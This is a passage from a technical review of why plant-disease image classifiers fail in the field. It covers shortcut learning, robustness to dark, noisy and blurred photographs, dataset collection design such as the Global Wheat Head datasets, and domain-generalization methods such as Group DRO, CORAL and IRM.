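The maps are still weak evidence about the cause of the errors. TinyCNN's final grid has 14 × 14 cells, and its layer sizes imply that each cell responds to a square 63 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. A hot cell just beside a leaf may therefore be responding to the leaf. The 80% figure also needs a baseline, because if a leaf fills a fifth of the frame, 80% of evenly spread heat would fall outside it. Ho-Lam and Nguyen found equally high shares of heat outside the leaf in some photographs that the network correctly called healthy. They interpret this as the network being right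 for the wrong reasons, but it also means that a high share does not distinguish errors from correct answers. They call the measure a qualitative diagnostic, partly because it depends on how one outlines the leaf.

Heat maps also cannot highlight something that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a coloured patch added to the training photographs. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and a Grad-CAM map of such a mistake could not show why, because the patch was missing. Field photographs likewise lack PlantVillage's plain backgrounds. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested several explanation methods on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The methods did poorly when the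 user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that score parts of the image also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the network did not use.

Examining individual neurons has been inconclusive. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a type of visual feature, such as edges or texture, in background patches. They confirmed 27.4% of the pairings, but the share was no higher in datasets whose patches were easier to classify. They caution that such associations do not establish which features drive a decision.

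### Changing one factor and retraining

Changing only the suspected cue and retraining the model gives stronger evidence of cause. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) did this with an object detector and a shortcut that came from the labelling. Annotators had mostly drawn boxes around whole leaves for mosaic virus, but around single lesions or small diseased areas for the other five diseases. The detector raised 12,221 false alarms on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato, none of which contained grapes. Mosaic virus accounted for 65.7% of these false alarms, although it had only 4.9% of the training boxes.

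Wang then shrank the mosaic virus boxes and retrained. False alarms on the other crops fell by 66%. On grape images, the detector's average precision for mosaic virus, a score from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.76 to 0.46. Scores for the other diseases changed no more than they did between training runs with different random seeds. Testing on grape images alone would have shown only the drop in average precision.

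In the reverse experiment, Wang enlarged the boxes for black rot, which had been the smallest of any disease, to the size of whole leaves. The retrained detector raised no false alarms for black rot on the other crops. Large boxes had strengthened the mosaic virus shortcut, but they were not enough to create one for another disease. Why the detector defaulted to mosaic virus remains unknown.

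## Dark, noisy and blurred photographs

A classifier that labels a leaf correctly in a clear photograph can fail when a photograph of the same leaf against the same background is dim, blurred by camera movement or heavily compressed. Sometimes the lesion is no longer visible, even to a plant pathologist. In other cases a person can still see it easily, but the pixel values lie outside the range of the training images. Training can teach a model to handle unfamiliar pixel values, but not to detect a lesion that the image doesn't show.

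### What poor light and movement do to a picture

Each pixel of a camera sensor counts photons, the particles of light that reach it during the exposure. Photons arrive at random. A pixel that should receive N of them on average will typically be off by about √N, an error known as shot noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore

SNR = N / √N = √N

With 10,000 photons per pixel, the ratio is 100. With 100 photons, it is 10.

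Suppose a lesion reflects 5% less light than the healthy tissue around it. At 10,000 photons per pixel, the lesion is 500 photons darker and the noise is about 100, so a single pixel is enough to show it. At 100 photons, the difference is 5 and the noise is 10. Averaging neighbouring pixels divides the noise by the square root of the number of pixels, so it would take about 100 pixels to make the lesion equally distinct. A large blotch therefore remains visible in dim light much better than the small specks of an early infection.

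The sensor's electronics add noise of their own. If that noise is equivalent to r photons, the signal-to-noise ratio for N photons becomes N / √(N + r²). With r = 10, this makes almost no difference at 10,000 photons but lowers the ratio from 10 to about 7 at 100 photons.

A camera can compensate for dim light in several ways, each with a drawback. *A Robust Illumination-Invariant Camera System for Agricultural Applications* (Silwal, Parhar and colleagues, 2021) gives an equation in which a pixel's signal grows with the light on the scene, the exposure time and the pixel's area, and falls with the square of the lens's f-number (a lower f-number means a wider opening). Opening the lens leaves less of the plant in focus. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. A longer exposure collects more light but increases motion blur. A camera on a sprayer travelling at 7.2 km/h, or 2 metres per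 second, moves 20 mm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. A lesion 2 mm wide would smear along that path and keep about a tenth of its contrast.

| Condition | Effect on the pixels | Loss of lesion detail |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | More noise relative to the signal | Small, faint lesions go first |
| Motion or focus blur | Neighbouring pixels mix | Anything smaller than the blur fades |
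| Overexposure (clipping) | All values above the sensor's limit become equal | Total in the clipped area |
| Heavy JPEG compression | Fine variation disappears | Texture and small spots |
| Colour cast | Red, green and blue change by different factors | None, unless a colour clips |
| Moderate brightening or darkening | All values change by a similar factor | None, unless values clip |

The last two rows describe changes that software could reverse given the factors. These changes can still cause errors, because yellowish light on a healthy leaf may look like the yellowing that some diseases cause.

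In a field test in Tanzania, reported in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis* (2019), Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues ran a detector on still photographs of 120 diseased cassava leaves and then, through a phone app, on live video of the same leaves. Accuracy for brown streak disease was 73% on the stills and 35% on the video. Accuracy for mosaic disease and green mite damage did not differ significantly between stills and video. Brown streak symptoms are spread over the leaf and contrast weakly with it. Ramcharan and colleagues suggest that this makes them more sensitive to motion blur and video compression, though they did not test the two separately. They also shaded the leaves with an umbrella on sunny days and wiped off water and dirt, so neither score measures accuracy in harsh sunlight.

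### ImageNet-C and its versions for leaves

Researchers measure such effects one at a time by damaging good photographs with software. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard method. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, at five severities each. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Models under test should not have trained on these corruptions.

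Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For model f and corruption c, with E the share of images that a model gets wrong at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7, so on average it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. It made only 55% as many on clean images, so corruption removed much of its advantage. A second score, the relative mCE, compares how much corruption raises each model's error. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress on this score from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

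De Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Field*, applied the same method to 4,000 photographs of mango leaves in eight classes. For a small network designed for mango leaves, the F1 averaged over the five severities ranged from 0.993 under the least damaging type of corruption to 0.235 under altered contrast. All five networks did badly under strong noise. The higher scores are probably inflated, because the researchers corrupted the whole collection, including the training photographs. The small network's 0.993 is higher than the 0.97 it scored on clean test images.

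*AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a test on held-out images only. Its network sorts photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd into 12 classes. The photographs have controlled lighting and a uniform background, and accuracy on the clean test set was 99.57%.

| Corruption | Accuracy at milder severities | Accuracy at the worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Above 95% up to severity 4 | 67.81% |
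| Blur | Above 90% up to severity 4 | 64.06% |
| Noise | 97.11% at severity 2, 67.33% at severity 3 | 20.16% |
| Brightening | 90.21% at severity 1 | 23.85% |
| Darkening | Similar to brightening | 23.21% |

Mild brightening lowered this network's score by more than nine points, although it should leave most lesions visible. *AgroVisNet* attributes the weakness to the controlled lighting of the training images, which included no strong noise or large changes in exposure. The table does not establish that blur matters less than brightness in a field, because severity 3 of one corruption is not comparable to severity 3 of another, and neither corresponds to a measured time of day or camera speed.

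### Vision-language models and paired evaluation

More recent benchmarks extend the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from four open-weight families under 133 corrupted settings. On a general test of visual questions, strong darkening lowered the nine main models' average accuracy by only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Resampling and geometric distortion lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

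The 8.1 points lost to glass blur are about a sixth of what the images contributed, because the models answered about 40% of the questions correctly without any picture and the images added only about 47 points. The corruptions also rank differently than they did for mango leaves. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of a picture, was among the least harmful corruptions for the mango networks but among the most harmful for the vision-language models. A developer therefore cannot apply a ranking of corruptions from one kind of model to another.

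Average accuracy can also hide changes in the predictions for individual images. If a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly before corruption and 85 afterwards, it may have lost five correct answers, or lost 15 and gained ten. Paired evaluation compares the predictions for each image before and after the change. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes into five groups: a right answer that turns wrong, a wrong answer that turns right, the same wrong answer twice, two different wrong answers, and a right answer that stays right. The fall in accuracy equals the share of images in the first group minus the share in the second.

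In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found that mild corruption sometimes raised the models' accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. Corruption can also lower a model's confidence in a correct diagnosis below the level an app requires. The farmer then gets no answer, but the accuracy score does not change.

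Wei and colleagues also used paired synthetic and physical results to test whether synthetic corruptions can help choose which images to test physically. Their photographs had been shown on a screen and printed, then recaptured with a second camera under many light and camera settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the correctly classified originals by the average probability the classifier gave the right class under 18 synthetic corruptions. Under mild physical conditions, the riskiest 20% of images, those with the lowest averages, contained 67% of the failures on screen recaptures and 45% of those on prints. When images were ranked by confidence on the clean image instead, the figures were 58% and 36%, and a random choice would give 20%. Under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking based on synthetic corruptions was barely better than chance.

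### Training on damaged images

The simplest remedy is to augment the training images with random noise and varied exposure. A model that relies on single pixels or one exact shade of green then makes more training errors than one that relies on larger patterns.

Indirect evidence suggests that exposure to imperfect images helps. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares networks trained on real photographs with counterparts trained on generated images. Under shot noise, a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs fell from 80.1% to 56.3%, while its counterpart fell from 42.9% to 5.1%. The paper's explanation is that real photographs already contain noise and blur, which generated images lack. But the counterpart was a much weaker model from the start, so this difference in training images may not be the only reason for its larger drop.

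*AgroVisNet* compares training with and without augmentation on crop images. Without augmentation, accuracy on clean test images rose from 99.04% to 99.20%, or three more correct images out of 1,870, and training took less than a third of the time. The comparison used only clean images, so it doesn't measure how much augmentation helps in poor light.

A model trained on one corruption often fails on another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which training on one type of blur was not enough for other types, and training on several could slightly lower performance. Mixing augmentations is meant to avoid this problem. AugMix, a well-known version, applies several random chains of alterations to copies of a photograph, blends the results with the original, and penalizes the model when its predictions for the different versions differ. The model therefore trains on a wide range of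 mild damage instead of a few fixed kinds. None of this helps when the lesion is no longer visible, and it is then better for an app to reject the photograph and ask for another.

### Enhancing the image first

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and enhance its input images. Brightening a dark photograph brings its pixel values closer to those of the training images, but it multiplies signal and noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Denoising, which replaces each pixel with an estimate based on its surroundings, can suppress random speckle, but a lesion one or two pixels wide looks much like speckle and may also disappear. Enhancement therefore helps mainly with unfamiliar pixel values. Some methods address the same problem inside the network by updating its normalization statistics.

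Making images more consistent does not always make a network more accurate. In *Controlled Lighting and Illumination-Independent Target Detection for Real-Time Cost-Efficient Applications*, Arad, Kurtser and colleagues (2019) photographed sweet peppers in a Dutch greenhouse with and without a flash, in quick succession. They subtracted the second picture from the first, leaving approximately the light from the flash alone. This reduced the standard deviation of hue among ripe pepper pixels from 0.203 to 0.045, which helps a program that finds peppers by colour thresholds. But a neural detector did not perform significantly differently on the two kinds of image, with an average precision of 0.837 on the subtracted images and 0.841 on the plain flash images. The detector had trained on images from the same greenhouse and had apparently learned to handle the variation. Subtraction also makes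 the picture noisier, because it combines the random errors of two exposures.

Silwal and colleagues photographed one outdoor scene every 20 minutes from noon to sunset and measured how closely each picture resembled the first. As the light changed, both ordinary images and high-dynamic-range images, which combine several exposures, came to look very different from the noon picture. Images taken with a strong flash still closely resembled it.

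### Flash, hoods and work at night

A machine that carries a camera can also carry lamps. The lamps that Silwal and colleagues built draw about 1.2 kilowatts and flash for 200 to 250 microseconds, synchronised with a very short exposure. The flash is brighter than sunlight, and the exposure is too short for daylight to contribute much. At 2 metres per second, the camera moves no more than half a millimetre during a flash.

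They drove the system along a row of apple trees twice, once with the flash and once without, and trained detectors to find the fruit. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, reached an average precision of 0.836 after training on 94 flash images and 0.714 after training on 94 natural-light images. With only 20 flash images, it scored 0.809. They tested each version in the same kind of light it was trained on, so the gain combines better training images with easier test images, and a grower who installed the system would get both. With the sun shining into the lens, the flash version scored 0.71 and the natural-light version found almost no apples.

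Apples are larger and easier to find than most lesions, so the result may not carry over fully to disease. *Erwin* (2026), which describes a robot that maps disease in apple trees, reports that flash sharpened the contrast at the edges of cankers and dead shoot tips. It bases this on pictures and does not compare diagnostic accuracy. Arad and colleagues also point out that light from a flash weakens quickly with distance, so neighbouring rows turn dark and clutter the image less.

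A hood achieves the same control by blocking the sun. The Ecorobotix ARA, a sprayer that finds weeds with cameras, has a cover around its cameras and spray boom and lights the plants itself. Ecorobotix's specification, *ARA620 UHP Sprayer*, lists a speed of 7.2 km/h by day or night. A sprayer without a hood can avoid sunlight by working at night. However, GRDC's *Systems available in Australia*, a guide to spot sprayers from Australia's grain research body, notes that camera-based systems are designed for daylight and need additional high-intensity lighting on the boom after dark.

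Controlled lighting stabilizes exposure and colour and reduces blur, but it does not change the plant variety, the stage of the disease or how the leaves overlap. It also creates a new domain because flash photographs look different from the phone pictures in most collections. The model therefore needs at least some training images from the new camera. Farmers who photograph leaves with a phone can do little more than shade the leaf and hold the phone still.

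### Do synthetic corruptions stand for real conditions?

Two large comparisons seem to disagree. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using both synthetic corruptions and real photographs taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness. Models that did better on synthetic corruptions also tended to do better in real conditions, with a correlation of 0.759. They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall.

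Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and found little or no transfer from synthetic robustness to natural shifts, such as a new collection of photographs of the same kinds of object. Their method explains much of the disagreement. A model that is better on clean images is usually better on every other test too, and this alone produces a correlation. Taori and colleagues remove it by fitting a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the standard test. They call what remains effective robustness:

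ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted images. Most of the techniques they examined, including special augmentation, had a ρ near zero on natural shifts. Training against worst-case pixel changes was a partial exception. It raised ρ by 6.7 points on average in a test for errors between neighbouring video frames, but lowered overall accuracy so much that comparable models without such training still did better. Larger and more varied training sets gave the most consistent gains.

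Agnihotri and colleagues did not make this correction, so their 0.759 is best read as evidence that synthetic tests can help to choose between models, and as weaker evidence that making a model robust to added noise will make it robust outdoors. The correlation also depends on the type of corruption. It was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between synthetic brightness and real night. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

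Photon noise may be one reason for the poor match at night. If software divides the pixel values of a bright photograph by 100, signal and noise shrink together, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 100, apart from rounding. A real scene with a hundredth of the light has a ratio of 10, and often has headlights, coloured lamps and blur. A more faithful simulation would reduce the photon count first, then draw new noise for that count.

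Even a perfect simulation of dusk would cover only part of the difference between laboratory and farm photographs. Adding noise and blur to every photograph in PlantVillage doesn't put soil behind the leaves, change the plant variety or show an earlier stage of the disease.

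## The case for collecting images where the system will be used

The basic argument for collecting training images where a system will be used is that they can show conditions missing from curated images. A model cannot learn what copper residue on a leaf looks like, for example, from photographs of clean leaves. The most direct evidence comes from the OPTIMA trials, in which training on field photographs raised the carrot detector's F1 about tenfold.

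### From more images to better-chosen images

Mohanty and colleagues wrote in 2016 that more data, and more variable data, "alone will be sufficient to substantially increase the accuracy".

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also prioritize data in *Enhancing practicality of deep learning for crop disease identification under field conditions*, published in *Pest Management Science*. They tested networks from five convolutional families on 14 diseases of apple, potato and tomato.

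| Conditions | Accuracy | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 98.22% | 97.61% to 98.76% |
| Mixed | 91.76% | 90.76% to 92.31% |
| Field | 71.55% | 68.56% to 73.81% |

The choice of network made little difference. In field conditions, the best network scored about 5 points higher than the worst, while the gap between laboratory and field scores was about 27 points. Tian and colleagues conclude that richer and larger datasets matter more than new architectures. They also tried a separate model for each crop, which reduced confusion between crops but slightly increased confusion between diseases of the same crop.

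The mixed score supports collecting field images less strongly than it appears to. If 76% of the mixed test photographs came from laboratories, a weighted average of the laboratory and field scores would be 91.8% (0.76 × 98.22 + 0.24 × 71.55), even if field photographs in the training set had not helped at all. The gap between those two scores shows that the models are less accurate on field photographs, but not how much a given number of field images would improve them.

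Noyan argues that a drop as large as the one in 2016 may come from a bias in the dataset itself, in which case collecting more data will not help. He found such a bias in his eight-pixel experiment, and his example of an extended PlantVillage shows how careless additions can create another. Shibuya's cucumber results also suggest that more data alone is not enough.

Recent writing on datasets therefore focuses more on which images to collect. Xu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Plant disease recognition datasets in the age of deep learning*, argue that results on existing datasets overstate how well models perform, because most researchers split the datasets at random. They want new datasets whose training and test images deliberately come from different distributions. Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026), in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets*, criticize the heavy reliance on laboratory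 images and warn that better architectures alone may bring little practical benefit. They would also like models to use temperature, humidity and leaf wetness. Those readings could help, but if all the photographs of one disease came from the same wet week, a model could learn to recognize the weather instead of the disease.

### Removing a cue by design

Suppose a team collects 400 photographs of diseased leaves and 400 of healthy ones from two farms, farm A with red soil and farm B with dark soil. The last column shows how well a model could classify the leaves from soil color alone.

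| Design | Farm A: diseased / healthy | Farm B: diseased / healthy | Accuracy from soil alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class per farm | 400 / 0 | 0 / 400 | 100% |
| Partly crossed | 300 / 100 | 100 / 300 | 75% |
| Fully crossed | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 | 50% |

In the first design, a model can score 100% on a random test split using soil colour alone, and then classify every leaf as diseased on a third farm with red soil. In the last design, soil colour predicts disease no better than chance, so the model has to use other features.

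The farms don't need equal numbers. If 90 of 300 leaves on farm A are diseased and 30 of 100 on farm B, the share is 30% on both and the soil still gives nothing away. The general condition is

p(class | farm) = p(class)

for every farm in the collection. The same condition applies to anything else that varies between photographs.

| Factor | How it can give away the label | A way to prevent it |
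|---|---|---|
| Cultivar | Diseased leaves come mostly from susceptible varieties | Photograph healthy leaves of those varieties too |
| Growth stage | A late disease appears only on old leaves | Include healthy old leaves |
| Severity | One disease has only advanced cases, another only early ones | Grade severity and cover the range for each disease |
| Light | The team visits sick plots in the morning | Visit plots in random order |
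| Camera | One institute supplies one disease | Use every camera for every class |
| Operator | One person takes close-ups of lesions | Rotate people between classes |
| Season | One wet year supplies a whole class | Collect each class in several years |
| Region | A disease comes from a single district | Collect the other classes there as well |

Eight factors with three options each give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations per class, too many for anyone to cover. For separating healthy from diseased leaves, pairing takes less work. For each diseased leaf, the collector photographs a healthy one of similar age in the same plot, a minute later, with the same phone. This balances most of the factors between the healthy and diseased images.

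Pairing does not help a model tell two diseases apart if they occur on different farms. Growing infected plants on purpose can put both diseases on the same farm, but isolating the plants to keep the labels reliable can easily leave a field with only one disease, as happened with cucumber mosaic in Shibuya's training set.

Noyan's other option, holding a factor constant, removes the cue but means the model trains on a narrower range of images. This makes sense for a lamp that the company bolts to every sprayer, but much less for phones, because farmers will use whichever they own.

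A team that records the farm, date, hour, phone and photographer for every image can check its collection design before it trains an image model. It fits a simple classifier to predict the disease from those records alone. If the classifier is more accurate on held-out records than always guessing the most common class, the collection contains a cue that an image model could also learn. According to Xu and colleagues, most public plant disease datasets record only the type of disease, which makes this check impossible.

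### How many fields, and which to hold out

Photographs from one field resemble each other, so another image from the same field usually adds less than one from a new field. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number per field, and ρ is the correlation between results for two images from the same field. Suppose a team wants to estimate accuracy on unseen farms and ρ is 0.2. Then 10,000 test images from 10 fields give an estimate about as precise as 50 independent images would, while 1,000 images from 100 fields are equivalent to about 357. The formula shows why the number of images alone is a poor measure of a dataset, although it applies to estimates such as test accuracy and does not directly measure how much a model learns.

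Xu and colleagues recommend dividing training and test images by place and time. A team with twelve farms and three seasons could train on eight farms in the first two seasons and keep the rest for testing:

- The four new farms in the first two seasons test the effect of a new place.
- The eight old farms in the third season test the effect of a new season.
- The four new farms in the third season come closest to what a customer will experience.

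With equal numbers of images per farm and season, this leaves only four ninths of the collection for training. The team can then train its final model on the whole collection, but it will have no unseen farm left to test that model on.

### The Global Wheat Head datasets

Wheat researchers have built a collection of this kind and then had to repair it. Breeders count wheat heads, which carry the grain, because the number per square metre is a major component of yield. Counting by hand is slow and typically off by around 10%. A detector can count the heads by drawing a box around each one in a photograph taken from above, but earlier detectors had mostly been trained on images from a single institution.

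The first release of the *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset* (David, Madec and colleagues, 2020) combined images from nine institutions in France, Switzerland, Britain, Canada, Japan, China and Australia. Because the cameras varied, one pixel covered anywhere from 0.10 to 0.62 mm. The team rescaled the images to make the wheat heads more similar in size, then cut them into squares 1,024 pixels wide, which produced 4,698 images with 188,445 labelled heads.

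The institutions also needed common rules for what counted as a head. Annotators labelled a partly hidden head only if they could see at least one spikelet, the small unit that holds the grains. They labelled a head at the edge of the picture only if more than 30% of its base was visible. For collections without labels, a detector trained on two labelled collections drew boxes and people corrected them. This was four times as fast as labelling by hand. Two reviewers from outside the contributing institution then checked the result, and large disagreements led to another round.

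David and colleagues also drew up a minimum set of records. For each session it includes the date, coordinates, growth stage, camera and vehicle. For each image it includes the wheat variety, sowing density, shutter speed and distance to the crop.

They held out whole regions, training on Europe and North America and testing on Australia, Japan and China. However, a single Japanese collection supplied 994 of the 1,276 test images, and more than 68% of all the images came from Europe. Every photograph came from a field, but the dataset was still curated in one respect, because the team had removed pictures from early growth stages in which the heads were hard to see.

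A public competition with 2,245 teams exposed inconsistent labels and the unbalanced test set. For the second release, described in *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021*, David, Serouart and colleagues (2021) relabelled the images, discarded a few poor ones and covered more growth stages. They added 1,722 images, including the first from the United States, Mexico, Sudan, Norway and Belgium. The dataset then had 6,515 images and 275,187 wheat heads from 16 institutions in 12 countries.

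The team also changed what counts as a domain. In 2020, a domain was generally one location and one sensor, with several growth stages mixed together. But wheat heads look different at different stages, since young ones are still partly inside the leaf sheath and ripe ones bend and overlap. The team therefore redefined a domain as a single session, with one experiment, one vehicle and one sensor. The number of domains rose from 11 to 47, partly because the team split old ones.

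The scoring changed as well. The first competition averaged over all test images, so the largest collections dominated. The new score averages within each domain first:

score = (1/D) Σ_d (1/n_d) Σ_i TP / (TP + FN + FP)

D is the number of domains, n_d is the number of images in domain d, and TP, FN and FP are the numbers of correct boxes, missed heads and false boxes in image i. Suppose a detector scores 0.8 on the Japanese collection of 994 images and 0.4 on each of the other three collections in the 2020 test set. Its average score is 0.71 over images but 0.50 over domains. However, averaging over domains gives tiny domains as much weight as large ones. One Australian session has 39 labelled heads in 16 images, so a few mistakes there can move the score noticeably.

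The second release is more varied but still uneven. Europe's share fell to 56%, but Africa has only the 30 images from Sudan. David and colleagues expect the additions to make models more robust, and a map of image features shows that the new images fill gaps between the old training and test sets. However, they did not train the same detector on both releases to test whether the additions help. Wheat heads are much easier to recognize than early infections, so disease datasets would need more expert labour for the same number of images.

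### Weeding machines that collect their own data

Some companies get field images as a by-product of selling machines. Carbon Robotics makes the LaserWeeder, which finds weeds with cameras and kills them with lasers. Its chief executive, Paul Mikesell, told the trade magazine Farm Equipment that machines in 15 countries have catalogued plants on every pass since 2022. The company has trained its model on 150 million labelled plants.

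Mikesell also described how such systems are usually improved. The software flags plants when its confidence falls below about 80% to 90%, people label the important images, and the company retrains the model. AgFunderNews' *Frontier AI heads to the farm with Carbon Robotics' Large Plant Model* explains that the same weed can look different in another soil or climate. According to Mikesell in SlashGear's *New AI Model Lets Farm Robots Identify Weeds*, such a change until recently required new labels and about 24 hours of retraining. Carbon Robotics now says on its product page, *Carbon AI*, that a farmer can adapt the model immediately by selecting two or three photographs of the field.

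All of this comes from a company that sells the machines, and none of it measures accuracy on farms that supplied no images. The machines also collect images only from customers' fields, and Farm Equipment reports that cost has slowed their adoption on row crops, so high-value crops probably dominate the data. Flagging by confidence misses any plant that the model gets wrong with high confidence, an error that a shortcut can cause. Labelling a random sample of unflagged plants would catch some of those errors.

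John Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, which develops camera-guided sprayers, works in a similar way. Its director of computer vision told Vision Systems Design that the company regularly adds newly labelled images to a database of millions (*John Deere Uses Machine Vision and Machine Learning to Automate Agriculture*). Both companies already have cameras in the field, so an extra photograph costs them very little. Adding one to a disease dataset costs more if a pathologist has to visit the plant.

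### Cost, rare diseases, disputed labels and new seasons

The usual objection is the effort required. *From laboratory to field*, which studies how to identify field diseases from few examples, notes that collecting images under different weather conditions takes a great deal of time and expert labour. Xu and colleagues suggest labelling only some of the images and inviting people in many places to upload their own. Crowdsourcing adds variety with less effort, but each grower tends to send images of the diseases on one farm, taken with one phone. This recreates the two-farm problem unless many growers send images of each disease.

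Images of rare diseases are harder to collect. If one leaf in 500 has a disease, a team that photographs leaves at random needs about 50,000 of them to get 100 cases. If the disease occurs on 5% of farms, a team that visits 20 random farms has a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰). Going straight to known outbreaks saves effort, but then all the images of the disease come from a handful of farms.

Experts also disagree about what they see. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which three experts averaged only 85.9% accuracy on 999 wheat images. The collection, from *Classification of wheat diseases using deep learning networks* (2023), has healthy plants and four leaf diseases, photographed in fields and glasshouses. The experts probably misjudge many of the same ambiguous leaves, which would limit how much a majority vote helps. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would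 be right about 95% of the time. A PCR test, which detects the pathogen's genetic material, can settle some of the ambiguous cases at extra cost. Wrong labels matter as much in the test set as in training, because a perfect model would score only 90% if a tenth of the test labels were wrong.

Seasonal change is the most serious difficulty, because images collected where the system will be used can only show past seasons. Earlier photographs of the OPTIMA apple orchard, for example, could not have prepared the detector for the copper sulfate on the leaves in 2021. Collecting images over several years helps to the extent that the next season resembles one of those years. Otherwise the team has to photograph the crop again early in each season and retrain, which would be practical for most growers only if a small number of labelled images were enough.

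## The case for training methods that work across domains

Nobody can photograph every farm, so a disease app will be used on farms that supplied no training images. Nogami and colleagues note that it is still hard to collect images diverse enough to cover unseen fields. Supporters of domain generalization therefore want a model to learn which links between image and disease hold on all the farms in its training data, and to rely on those links at new farms.

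Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that developers usually shuffle together images from different sources, and so lose the information about what changes from one source to the next that this requires. Suppose 80% of cow photographs from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. The link between cows and grass is strong, but it varies between the countries, which suggests that it may not hold elsewhere, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

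### Ordinary training and three alternatives

Write R_d(f) for the average loss of model f on the n_d training images from domain d. Ordinary training pools all n images, so it minimizes

Σ_d (n_d / n) R_d(f)

In ordinary training, a farm that supplies 90% of the images gets 90% of the weight. Even if every farm had equal weight, a model could have a low average error and still do badly on some farms. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules, one with an error of 0.3 in every domain and another with no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

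**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimization) would pick the first. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the loss of the worst group:

max_d R_d(f)

The groups can be farms, or combinations of a label and a known nuisance factor, such as diseased leaves on dark soil. The method assumes that real-world data will be a mixture of the training groups, so the assumption doesn't hold for a farm unlike any of them.

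**CORAL** (correlation alignment) makes a network's features look statistically alike in every domain. Features here are the numbers in one of the network's last layers, from which it computes its answer. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed the method for adaptation to unlabelled target images and matched only the covariances, which record how features vary together. Later benchmarks apply it between training domains and match the means as well. Apart from scaling constants, the objective is

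Σ_d (n_d / n) R_d(f) + λ Σ_{a<b} ( ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖² )

where μ_a is the mean of the features in domain a, C_a is their covariance matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term has to stay, because a network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same features. CORAL assumes that useful features are equally common everywhere. If half the leaves on one farm are diseased and a tenth on another, even a perfect lesion detector has a mean of 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second, so CORAL penalizes it.

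**Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** allows a feature to be more common on one farm than another, as long as it means the same thing on both. Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them. They then minimize

Σ_d R_d(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier for Φ in every domain d

This is hard to solve directly, so in practice they replace the condition with a penalty:

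Σ_d [ R_d(f) + λ (∂R_d(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number that multiplies the model's scores. The derivative is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in domain d. If larger scores would help on one farm and smaller ones on another, the same score means different things on the two farms, and the penalty is positive. IRM assumes that some set of features gives the same probability of disease in every domain, and that the training domains differ enough to expose the features that do not.

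### Two farms where the soil gives opposite hints

Suppose half the leaves on each of two farms are diseased. On both farms, 80% of diseased leaves have a visible spot and 20% of healthy leaves have a harmless one, so the spot agrees with the diagnosis for 80% of leaves. On farm A, red soil lies behind 90% of diseased leaves and 10% of healthy ones. On farm B, these shares are reversed. Among leaves with the same diagnosis, spots and soil are unrelated. Farm A supplies 90% of the photographs.

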